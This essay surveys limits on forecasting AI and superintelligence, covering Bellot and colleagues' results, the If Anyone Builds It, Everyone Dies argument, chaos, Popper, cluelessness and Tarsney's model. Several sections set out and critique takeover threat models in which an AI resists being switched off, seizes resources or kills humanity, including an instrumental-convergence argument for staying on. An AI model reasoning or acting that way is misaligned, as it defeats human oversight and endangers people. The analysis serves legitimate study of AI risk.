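Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the rule it used to choose moves. Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport because he knows where the friend means to go. If he had got into the wrong car, his prediction about the destination would be wrong.

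Chess also has fixed rules, so the weaker player at least knows every possible move. Outside chess, a superintelligence might use facts that people have not discovered. According to Yampolskiy, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that chemistry is so well understood that even a very intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. They thought a superintelligence might find strategies in human psychology that nobody would recognise in advance, because psychology is much less well understood and methods of persuasion have often surprised people. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, similarly argued that forecasters can use the laws of physics to exclude some futures even after machines become dominant.

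Any ratings for humanity and a superintelligence are also assumptions, because there is no record of contests between them. Chess ratings come from thousands of games that began from equal positions. A grandmaster with plenty of time should beat an excellent program that starts without its queen, even if their ratings favor the program. People would control the power stations and the armies at the start of any conflict with AI. How long that advantage lasted would depend on how much of this infrastructure and military force they had already put under AI control.

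Finally, a chess program can win only if its opponent loses. People can achieve many of their aims without anyone else losing, and an AI's success need not harm them unless its aims conflict with theirs.

Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict what it will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) works out how much an observer can infer from an agent's past behaviour. It assumes that the agent always chooses what it believes will best serve its goal, and that it has learned the true effects of its choices in the setting where people have watched it.

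Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Success also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Observers have complete figures on how each treatment has worked for past patients. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a healthy level. At least two sets of beliefs about causes fit the figures perfectly. Under the first, B will succeed in 80% of the new patients and A in 20%. Under the second, A will succeed in 80% and B in 40%. The AI will prefer B if it holds the first set and A if it holds the second, but observers cannot tell from its record which it holds.

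Sometimes the record is enough to rule a choice out. In a case like this one, the observers can be sure that the AI will not choose A if two percentages add up to more than 100: the share of patients on B who had healthy blood pressure and did well, and the share of patients on A who had healthy blood pressure and did badly. In the example these are 40% and 20%, which is too little to exclude A. If nearly all the patients had already had healthy blood pressure, the figures might have been 70% and 50%, and the observers could have excluded it. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to new situations that resemble common old ones, but not to unfamiliar ones, and a superintelligence would probably create many unfamiliar situations by changing the world around it.

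This result holds even when the agent is no smarter than its observers. The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young had likewise shown in 2001 that perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other in some games. Greater intelligence is therefore only one of several sources of unpredictability.

### Forecasting extinction without the route

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess argument to make the most confident forecast in this field. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. Similarly, they expect that the smarter a superintelligence is, the harder it will be to predict its next action, but the safer it will be to assume it will achieve its goals.

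The introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Quirk quotes two of its examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can predict which numbers a lottery will draw or where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it falls into hot water, but anyone can predict that a single lottery ticket will not win and that the ice will melt. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the easy call about AI is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

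The book includes a detailed story in which an AI kills everyone. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says the story "isn't a prediction" because any one detailed scenario is improbable. It argues that the ending is more predictable than the route because many routes lead to it.

They argue roughly as follows. Developers train an AI until it behaves as they want, but they do not write its goals, and the goals that training produces will differ from the ones they intended. The book's main comparison is with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception. Whatever its goals are, a superintelligence will want resources to pursue them, and will want to prevent anyone from switching it off or building a rival. It will be capable enough to succeed. People are made of and live on resources that it could use for something else, and hardly any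 of its possible goals would be best served by keeping people alive.

Because of instrumental convergence, the argument doesn't depend on knowing the AI's goal. The researcher Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, before Bostrom named it. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose later among 99 others. If each of the 100 states is equally likely to be the one it prefers, staying on is better in 99 cases out of 100. *Vingean uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to an alien machine. Anyone who found superconducting cables inside it could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

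### Objections to the forecast

The model's weak point is the phrase "equally likely". Goertzel's point about random minds applies here, since engineers do not choose an AI's goals at random. In the model's defence, training rewards behaviour, and many different goals produce the same good behaviour during training. Bellot and colleagues give this defence some support by proving that a perfect record can leave an agent's later choices undetermined. But those choices may turn out well or badly. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that extinction is nearly certain requires almost all the goals that training is at all likely to produce to be fatal to people, and neither the theorem nor the small model establishes that proportion.

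Bostrom once also reasoned from goals to outcomes but reached a different conclusion. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, he suggested that the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that it would then have the power to reshape the world according to those values. To predict the future, he reasoned, one would need to work out what values influential people will hold when they create it. Bostrom and the book agree that the goals of a superintelligence would decide the result, but they disagree about whether its makers can choose those goals. The chess example does not address that engineering question.

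Another difficulty is that an AI could want more resources without taking everything. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that spread through the solar system could spare the planet and give up very little energy. Yudkowsky has replied that the AI would still need a reason to give up even that much. A billionaire could give any stranger a trivial share of his fortune but generally does not. People left alive might also build a competing AI. The reply is strong if the AI cares nothing for people but weaker if it cares slightly, and training on human writing and human approval might well produce slight concern.

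Intelligence may also bring less power than the argument needs. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) discusses an objection from the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who pointed out that Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not reliably predict or control one. MIRI argues that the general abilities behind planning and invention are useful for winning conflicts, and that machine minds are easier to redesign and much easier to multiply than brains. Hawking's main handicap was physical, and he could have asked someone to pick up the cat, just as an AI with money and an internet connection could hire people. Still, the objection shows that the forecast requires an AI with some means of acting as well as a better mind.

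The many routes an AI could take do not make up for doubts about these premises. The premises' probabilities multiply like those of the steps in a scenario, so five premises at 90% each would give the conclusion a 59% chance, far below the certainty expressed in the book's title.

A theory that predicts how a process will end should usually also predict something about the middle. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to strike the Earth can say where it will be next month, and climate models that cover 2100 also cover 2040. The ice cube's fate is easy to predict partly because people have watched so much ice melt. The book's reasoning does imply that trained systems will develop aims nobody intended, and that more capable ones will have more reason to resist being changed. Researchers can look for both in today's models. Finding them would support two of the book's premises but would not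 show whether almost all such aims are fatal.

### Limits for any predictor

A superintelligence would have trouble predicting the world too. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a constant factor in each period of time. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom is as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Even if measurements could somehow be a million times finer, a predictor could predict fewer than nine more bounces.

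*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), an AI conference paper, tests how far ahead one can forecast using an equation in which each value is the square of the last one minus 1.9. With one value a second and a starting error of a ten-billionth of a metre, a forecast remains usable for 49 seconds. Making the measurement a million times more accurate extends that only to 74 seconds. Even if the starting error is the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, the forecast lasts only about three times as long as the first one. The paper also cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

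The paper goes too far in concluding that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. In one of its supporting experiments, the chess engine Stockfish gained little from searching more positions beyond a certain point. Yet the paper reports that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish, so a different design could surpass Stockfish's limits. The paper also concedes that a small advantage can be decisive, since a trader who can see five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market.

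In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that noise, missing data and limited computing time restrict every predictor, but sees no reason to think that people are already close to the limits these impose. His review of research on expertise suggests that an AI might struggle where feedback is poor. Weather forecasters and chess masters become good because they find out quickly whether they were right, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts get much poorer feedback and gain less from experience. A superintelligence trying to foresee how a government would react to an unprecedented crisis would also have few past cases to learn from.

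An agent that can respond as events unfold often doesn't need a long forecast. A skilled pinball player cannot predict the twelfth bounce, but keeps the ball in play by watching it and using the flippers. A superintelligence could likewise prefer plans that it can correct along the way, so chaos is a weak reason to expect it to fail.

Chaos is more of a problem for people who hope to predict an AI by running a copy of it in a simulation. The original would respond to weather, markets and crowds, and the simulated versions of these would soon diverge from the real ones. After a few weeks the copy might be making decisions about events that never happened.

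## Unforeseeable inventions and unknowable long-run effects

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, and his argument doesn't depend on a superior mind or a chaotic system. He was attacking historicism, his term for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict where a society is heading. Marxism was his main example. He criticised historicism in articles published in 1944 and 1945. When these came out as a book, *The Poverty of Historicism*, in 1957, he added a preface with a short argument that he considered a refutation.

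### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how human knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Even someone who thinks ideas are by-products of economic conditions can agree that the steam engine changed history. Mises Wire, the online magazine of an American libertarian institute, calls the second premise the key step. Popper reasons that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligence relies on a similar idea, that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's decisions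 could also make them.

This reason applies to predicting what a discovery will be, not to predicting that somebody will make one. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to read the human genome within 15 years, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. They could not have written down the sequence in 1990, but they knew what they were looking for, how fast the machines were improving and roughly how much work remained.

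The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow, because new knowledge can transform some parts of history and barely affect others. Everyone who will be 50 or older in 2075 has already been born, so a demographer can estimate how many of them there will be, although a cure for ageing or a war fought with new weapons would upset the estimate.

Popper accepted much of this. In the same preface he allowed that economists and others can predict what will happen under stated conditions. One such prediction, which may be right or wrong, is that if machines can do a job more cheaply than people, wages for that job will fall. But he ruled out unconditional prophecy about the whole course of a society. Forecasts that AI will kill everyone or bring a golden age are much closer to prophecy than the wage forecast is.

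AGI would make the first premise more important. If machines make discoveries much faster than people do, more of what happens in the following decades will depend on things nobody knows yet. Vinge's prediction horizon rests on the same worry, but Popper's argument applied just as well in 1957, when people made all the discoveries. Popper's argument therefore helps to explain Szabo's observation that people have always failed to foresee great social changes.

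### From Taleb's wheel to a dismissal of AI risk

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, gave a shorter version of this argument in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Olle Häggström quotes the passage in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker writing a report on the future for the tribe's chief planner. The report will miss nearly everything important if it leaves out the wheel, but a thinker who can describe the wheel already knows what one looks like, and so knows how to build it.

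The wheel suits Taleb's argument because it is so simple that describing it is most of the work of inventing it. Other inventions took much longer to build than to describe. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957. A tribal planner might also have made fairly good forecasts without foreseeing the wheel. People who drag heavy loads all day will probably find an easier way to move them, and a planner who expected that could have predicted more trade without being able to describe a wheel.

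The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi drew a far bolder conclusion from a similar idea in a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, where she and Häggström are both researchers. She discussed only disaster scenarios in which AI becomes smarter than people, not misuse or accidents. She said the claim that such AI is likely by 2030 rests on the idea that machines will soon build machines smarter than themselves. But she argued that nobody can say exactly what operations this would require, because if people knew, they would already have built the smarter machine. She concluded that the claim is "purely speculative" and that there is "no rational basis for concern".

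Häggström finds the conclusion ambiguous. It could mean that the probability of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is negligible, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. He thinks the argument fails either way, because nothing in it is specific to AI. Nobody has the full details of a technology before it is invented, so the same reasoning would make it irrational to worry about any future technology. It would also undermine economists' forecasts of growth, which depend mainly on new and better technology.

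He goes slightly too far in saying that people would already have built anything they knew how to build, since engineers can have a complete design but no money to build it. Hattiangadi could therefore allow for concern about a larger version of an existing weapon. But that would not help her with economic growth over the next 50 years, much of which will come from inventions that nobody has designed.

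Another weakness in her premise about operations is that engineers already build systems without knowing what operations those systems will need. Nobody at Google DeepMind could have written out the steps by which its AlphaFold program predicts a protein's shape. The engineers designed a network and a way of training it, and the training produced the steps. People might use the same approach to build a machine that surpasses them. A technology with no finished design is less likely to arrive by 2030 than one that needs only funding, so Hattiangadi's premise is a reason to lower the probability, but not to zero. She would need to weigh it against evidence such as the rapid growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

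### Rutherford, Szilard and the bomb

Häggström's best example comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told an audience that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings it would pass 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

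Szilard did not know in 1933 which element would behave like this. Chemists in Berlin discovered five years later, in December 1938, that uranium nuclei could split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was conceivable. Hattiangadi's reasoning would have justified dismissing the letter, because nobody yet knew how to build such a bomb.

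The letter is a good record of what people can and cannot foresee about an invention. It correctly predicted a bomb that could destroy a whole port, but wrongly suggested that the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by ship. Physicists could estimate the scale of the destruction because they had long known how much energy a nucleus contains. Rutherford knew this too. He was right that the methods of his day used more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one.

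A single famous case cannot show how often such warnings come true, because a forecaster also needs to know how many similar predictions failed. Historians remember Szilard, but few people remember the engineers who expected nuclear-powered cars. Szilard's case does show that a warning can be rational before anybody has a working design.

Popper's and Taleb's point holds for the content of a discovery, but forecasters can still estimate how likely a discovery is from the number of people working on it and their recent progress. They can also use physics to set limits on what the discovery could do, and they can sometimes foresee effects that do not depend on its details. These methods are weakest for something like a superintelligence, whose main effects would come from its choices and its own later inventions.

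The same reasoning applies to inventions that would make AI safe. Nobody today can describe a reliable way to control a superintelligence, but to infer that nobody will find one is to make Hattiangadi's mistake in reverse. The method would, however, have to be found before a superintelligence is built. Häggström points out that societies have usually learned from failed inventions, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could improve the design. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to do so.

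### Lenman on the consequences of ordinary acts

Even someone who knew every future invention might be unable to say whether a decision would turn out well. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman used this difficulty to attack consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarizes his argument, which starts from acts that affect who will exist, such as killing someone or having a child. These acts also affect which descendants will exist, so their effects multiply for as long as there are people, and the foreseeable ones are "a drop in the ocean". If rightness depends on all the effects, nobody can tell whether any such act was right, even Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. Since everyone can tell that this decision was wrong, Lenman concludes that consequentialism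 is false.

Only the part of the argument about ignorance matters for forecasting, and it does not depend on any view of ethics. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, explains Lenman's distinction between "visible" consequences, which people can know something about, and "invisible" ones, which they cannot. Suppose a doctor in 1750 saves a pregnant woman, and one of her descendants is Hitler. Her survival is the visible consequence, while the invisible ones include the Second World War.

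Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* that trivial acts have such effects too. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. A different person is then born, lives a different life and has different descendants.

Greaves argues that we can't dismiss an act's remote effects by assuming that they fade or cancel out. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared such effects to ripples on a pond, which die away, but the old woman's case suggests the opposite, since the number of people affected grows with each generation. To those who hope that the good and bad effects will cancel out, Greaves answers with the mathematics of random walks. If each effect adds 1 or subtracts 1 with equal chance, the total is on average about 8 away from zero after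 100 effects and about 80 away after 10,000. In general, the average distance after *n* effects is about √(2*n*/π). The total becomes small compared with the number of effects, but it keeps growing, and it soon outweighs the benefit of one person getting safely across a road.

Nobody can therefore be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman will make the world better in the end. Greaves accepts this but denies that it should trouble anyone. Helping her could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but *not* helping her is equally likely to do so. These possibilities cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two acts, leaving only the foreseeable benefit, which favours helping.

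Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. Someone about to see a book from an unfamiliar shelf might give "red" a probability of 1/2, because the cover is either red or not, but 1/10 if they list ten possible colours instead. Greaves replies that this contradiction refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical researchers often assume something similar when they begin a trial with no view about which treatment works, and few people would reject their results because of it. Burch-Brown is similarly hopeful, arguing from statistics in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even though nobody can trace the remote effects of a single act.

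### Reasons that do not balance

Greaves calls these cases simple, but she thinks others, which she calls complex, are a real problem. In a complex case, people have some reason to think the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, some reason to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators can estimate how many children's deaths it prevents. Saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and by affecting how many children families have. Some people argue that a larger population would do serious harm, and others that it would do good. The two sides use different evidence about different mechanisms, so their arguments are not symmetrical and the principle of indifference does not apply. Yim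 (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

Decisions about AI are mostly complex in this sense. Suppose a researcher discovers how to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. Publishing the method would help developers keep control of their systems, but it would also help a dictator replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Hinton's "no idea" makes more sense given that he and other researchers have many reasons for hope and for fear but no accepted way to weigh them against each other.

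One way to represent this state is with a range of probabilities. Suppose publishing would do 10 units of good if the helpful effects win out and 10 units of harm if they do not. A researcher who puts the chance of the good outcome at 30% expects a loss of 4 units, and one who puts it at 70% expects a gain of 4. If the evidence does not favour any figure between these, Greaves suggests, a rational person might have to keep the whole range in mind. She considers several rules for choosing:

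- A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. It would permit both publishing and keeping quiet.
- A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range. It would forbid both.
- A third rule makes it indeterminate which of the two acts is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising, because it best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

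She is not sure how much the problem matters. Choosing a career, having a child and going to war pose the same problem, and most people make such choices without despair. She suggests that someone paralysed by every inconclusive argument may have a psychological difficulty rather than any special insight into the future. She also takes seriously the traditional view that a rational person should settle on one probability and act on it. That would produce a decision, but two equally careful people might settle on 30% and 70%.

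### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Both kinds of cluelessness assume that people can at least list the possibilities. Economists and philosophers call cases where people cannot do this "unawareness". In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that people who think of a new possibility should keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same ratio. Under this rule, a detective who suspects the butler at 60% and the cook at 40%, and then thinks of the gardener and gives him 10%, would lower the butler to 54% and the cook to 36%.

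The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that a rational person who thinks of a new possibility need not always keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportion. A detective who suspects the butler and the cook might realize that the murderer could have come up a back staircase that only the cook uses. This new possibility also makes the cook more suspect compared with the butler. A new idea about AI could likewise change a forecaster's view of how likely the old ideas are compared with one another, so today's probabilities may not even be in the right proportion.

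A forecaster can set aside some probability for "something else", but this is of limited use because nobody can say what evidence would make it more likely, or whether it would be good or bad. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives a reason to expect bad surprises. The dangers to human survival that worry people most today, he writes, were "mostly unimaginable even 100 years ago" and arose from growing technological power. Further growth in that power might create new dangers.

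Writers had imagined some of these developments. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, artificial workers wipe out nearly all of humanity. But much other fiction described things that never happened, and no reader in the 1920s could have told which works to take seriously. New technology also brought benefits that few people had expected, such as antibiotics. This history is a reason to expect large surprises, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will be good or bad.

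### How quickly effects fade

Tarsney asked whether the difficulty of predicting the far future defeats longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions may affect the very distant future. His model deals with acts meant to put the world into a better state and keep it there, but later events can erase the difference these acts make. If researchers prevent a pandemic from destroying civilisation, a war might destroy it anyway 2,000 years later, leaving the world as it would have been if they had not acted.

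If such events arrive at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years, so that the effect survives, is

*e*^(−*rt*)

| Yearly rate of erasing events | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Tarsney starts counting 1,000 years from now, because he thinks nearer events may be predictable in more detail. He compares two ways for a charity to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. He deliberately sets this increase very low, at 2 chances in 100 trillion. To get this figure, he supposes that all of humanity's work over the thousand years could raise the chance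 by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that increase.

The result depends mainly on *r* and on how much there is to lose. If people stay on Earth and civilisation is worth the same amount each year, the expected benefit is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, and the research is a better choice than the health programmes only if *r* is below about 1 in 83 million per year. If people spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. Adding up *t*³ × *e*^(−*rt*) over all future years gives 6/*r*⁴, so making *r* ten times smaller makes the benefit 10,000 times larger. The research is then the better choice if *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 per year.

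Less pessimistic assumptions give a very different result. If spending $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and a civilisation that stays in the Solar System is worth 100 times as much per year as today's, Tarsney finds that the research is the better option at any *r* below about 0.6% a year. The model helps identify which assumptions matter, but it can't establish whether they are true.

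Uncertainty about *r* makes the expected effects last longer. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. At the average rate of about 0.5%, less than 1% of effects would survive 1,000 years. But if the lower rate is correct, 99% survive, so the overall chance of survival is about 50%. The published version of Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) makes the same point in a note, adding that the longer the world goes without an erasing event, the more likely it is that such events are rare. The case for longtermism can therefore depend on small probabilities of enormous benefits, which Tarsney says leaves it open to the charge of fanaticism. In another note, he tentatively concludes that even people who reject fanaticism should probably prioritize preventing extinction when that has the higher expected value.

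AI could raise *r* by designing powerful weapons that make erasing events more common, or a well-run superintelligence could lower it by preventing most of them. The decay is slow on the scale of a human life. At 0.1% a year, 97% of effects survive for 30 years, so the difficulty of predicting 10,000 years ahead is not a reason to ignore the 2050s.

### Extinction and permanent regimes

Extinction seems to be an exception to this decay, since an extinct species does not come back. Tarsney allows, though, that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or that a civilisation from elsewhere might arrive. He thinks it safe to assume that the chance of such a replacement is no more than one in a million per year. At that rate, there would be an even chance that nothing replaced humanity for nearly 700,000 years. For someone who cares about human beings in particular, a replacement would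 not make up for the loss at all.

Extinction is permanent, but preventing it makes a lasting difference only if people also survive the other dangers they will face. If those dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a civilisation saved from AI today would have a 37% chance of still existing in 1,000 years. Forecasters can therefore be confident about what follows extinction and still know very little about how much preventing it would achieve.

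AI also complicates the model's definitions. In Tarsney's model, researchers try to protect a state in which some intelligent civilisation exists in the reachable part of the universe. If a superintelligence killed everyone and built its own civilisation, that condition would still hold. Whether anything of value had survived would depend on whether the machines had experiences and on what one thinks matters, and the survival rate doesn't account for either.

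A permanent regime is harder to judge. Tarsney mentions that some institutions or values may become locked in, so that after a certain time they are very unlikely to change. People could then influence them only while they were still flexible. But he adds that people may understand societies too poorly to recognise which institutions or values will lock in. In a forum post about the model, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, MichaelA (2021) took the model as a reason to give slightly less priority to risks other than extinction.

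History gives little support to claims that a regime will be permanent. The Nazis' "thousand-year Reich" lasted 12 years. Regimes fall when dictators die, heirs quarrel, soldiers change sides or foreign armies invade. AI could weaken each of these causes. Machines could enforce a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death and fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse, and a regime that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Such a regime would still be exposed to natural disasters, faults in its own systems and the gradual change in goals that Goertzel expects in any AI that can modify itself.

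A regime would need a yearly chance of collapse below about 1 in 14,000 to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years. No government has existed long enough to show that this is achievable, and past governments are a poor guide to one run by machines. Preventing such a regime would have a lasting effect only if nobody set up a similar one later, and someone is more likely to do so if the technology that made it possible remains available.

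## Past predictions about AI and surveys of its researchers

Popper and Lenman asked what anyone could foresee in principle. People have been making predictions about AI for more than 70 years, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to judge their accuracy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines this record for evidence of which kinds of prediction deserve trust.

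### Four types of prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count any claim about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction, and they sort these claims into four types:

- *Timelines and outcomes* attach a date to a milestone, as Hassabis does when he gives even odds by the end of the decade.
- *Scenarios* describe what will follow if some condition holds, for example that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is easy to copy and cheap to run. This is a narrower meaning than the detailed stories that usually go by the name.
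- *Plans* hold that a course of action will reach a goal, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it.
- *Issues and metastatements* are claims about an approach or about the whole field. Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence belongs here.

They also ask whether each prediction is based on a model of causes, a trend, the record of similar cases (the "outside view"), a philosophical argument or somebody's judgement. Nearly all predictions involve some judgement. A forecaster can use the steady growth of computing power to work out when a computer will be as powerful as the brain, but still has to judge whether that computer would be intelligent.

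### Dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for AI's arrival. Armstrong and colleagues found the dates scattered over many decades, with no sign that forecasters were converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts.

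Over a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. A date 20 years away is close enough to interest readers but far enough off that forecasters rarely have to answer for it. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "20 years" in 2010 will have been right, even though they followed the same 20-year rule that misled people in 1960.

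### The Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique

In 1955 four scientists, including John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the next summer working on "artificial intelligence", a term the project introduced. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these that summer.

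Armstrong and colleagues classify the proposal as a plan that relied on expert judgement and, implicitly, on the outside view. Nobody had better credentials than the organisers, who were used to turning hard problems into simple models and then into working machines, and intelligence looked like another such problem. The proposal divides the task into parts and discusses several obstacles. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could do, so it seemed reasonable that understanding a sentence, which any child can do, would not be much harder.

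It took more than 60 years to build machines that use language well. One of the organisers had designed the IBM 701, which had about 9 kilobytes of memory. Anyone who expected such a machine to be intelligent was assuming that intelligence doesn't require most of what the brain does. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption was neither obviously right nor obviously wrong in 1955, and that the organisers should have said which parts of the work might turn out to be hard. The proposal was also too vague to test properly, since almost any summer's work might count as a significant advance on something.

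The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI researchers to alchemists. He observed that the field repeatedly went from early success to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty, and he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade too. His reasons were that human language is ambiguous, that people rely on context to understand it, and that they recognise objects by processes they are not aware of. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often right, and for the right reasons.

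Dreyfus went too far when he wrote that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about non-digital machines. Digital computers have since surpassed every human at chess, and today's language models cope well with ambiguous sentences. Dreyfus identified real obstacles but misjudged whether anyone would overcome them, and Häggström thinks Hattiangadi makes the same mistake.

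In 1965, Dreyfus predicted the course of AI better than the computer scientists did, although they had the stronger credentials. Most outsiders' predictions fail too, however. Dreyfus and Szilard are famous partly because they turned out to be right, so their success doesn't show that outsiders are generally better guides.

### When expert judgement can be trusted

The psychologist James Shanteau compared fields in which experts judge well with fields in which they judge badly, and concluded that the nature of the task matters more than the person. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, as Sotala's review of expertise also found, and when they face similar problems repeatedly. It also helps if the problem can be divided into parts and concerns things rather than behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues apply this list to AI.

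An anaesthetist meets both of the main conditions, because she sees within minutes whether a dose was right and gives thousands of doses in a career. Someone who forecasts when AGI will arrive may wait 20 years for a single result.

The long-run consequences of AI are much harder to forecast. The arrival of superintelligence would happen only once, so forecasters have no series of similar problems to learn from. Its effects may take a century to become clear, which is too late for forecasters to learn from them. Even after a good outcome, a catastrophe could still follow, so the question would never be quite settled. The result also depends on how governments, companies and perhaps the machines behave.

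Forecasters also benefit from feedback only if they use it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to check them. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. That is a good result for specific claims made ten years ahead. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned put the number correct at 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise trusting his model, which extends trends in computing, more than his judgement.

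Forecasters are more likely to be right about questions that resolve soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median one-year forecast for five benchmarks of AI research ability was mostly accurate. Many of these forecasters also thought that AI might have horrible consequences within about fifteen years, but their accuracy on the benchmarks is very weak evidence about whether they are right about this.

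### What AI researchers expect

Published predictions come only from people who chose to publish them, so they may not represent what AI researchers in general think. The research group AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by surveying everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published results are from 2023, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

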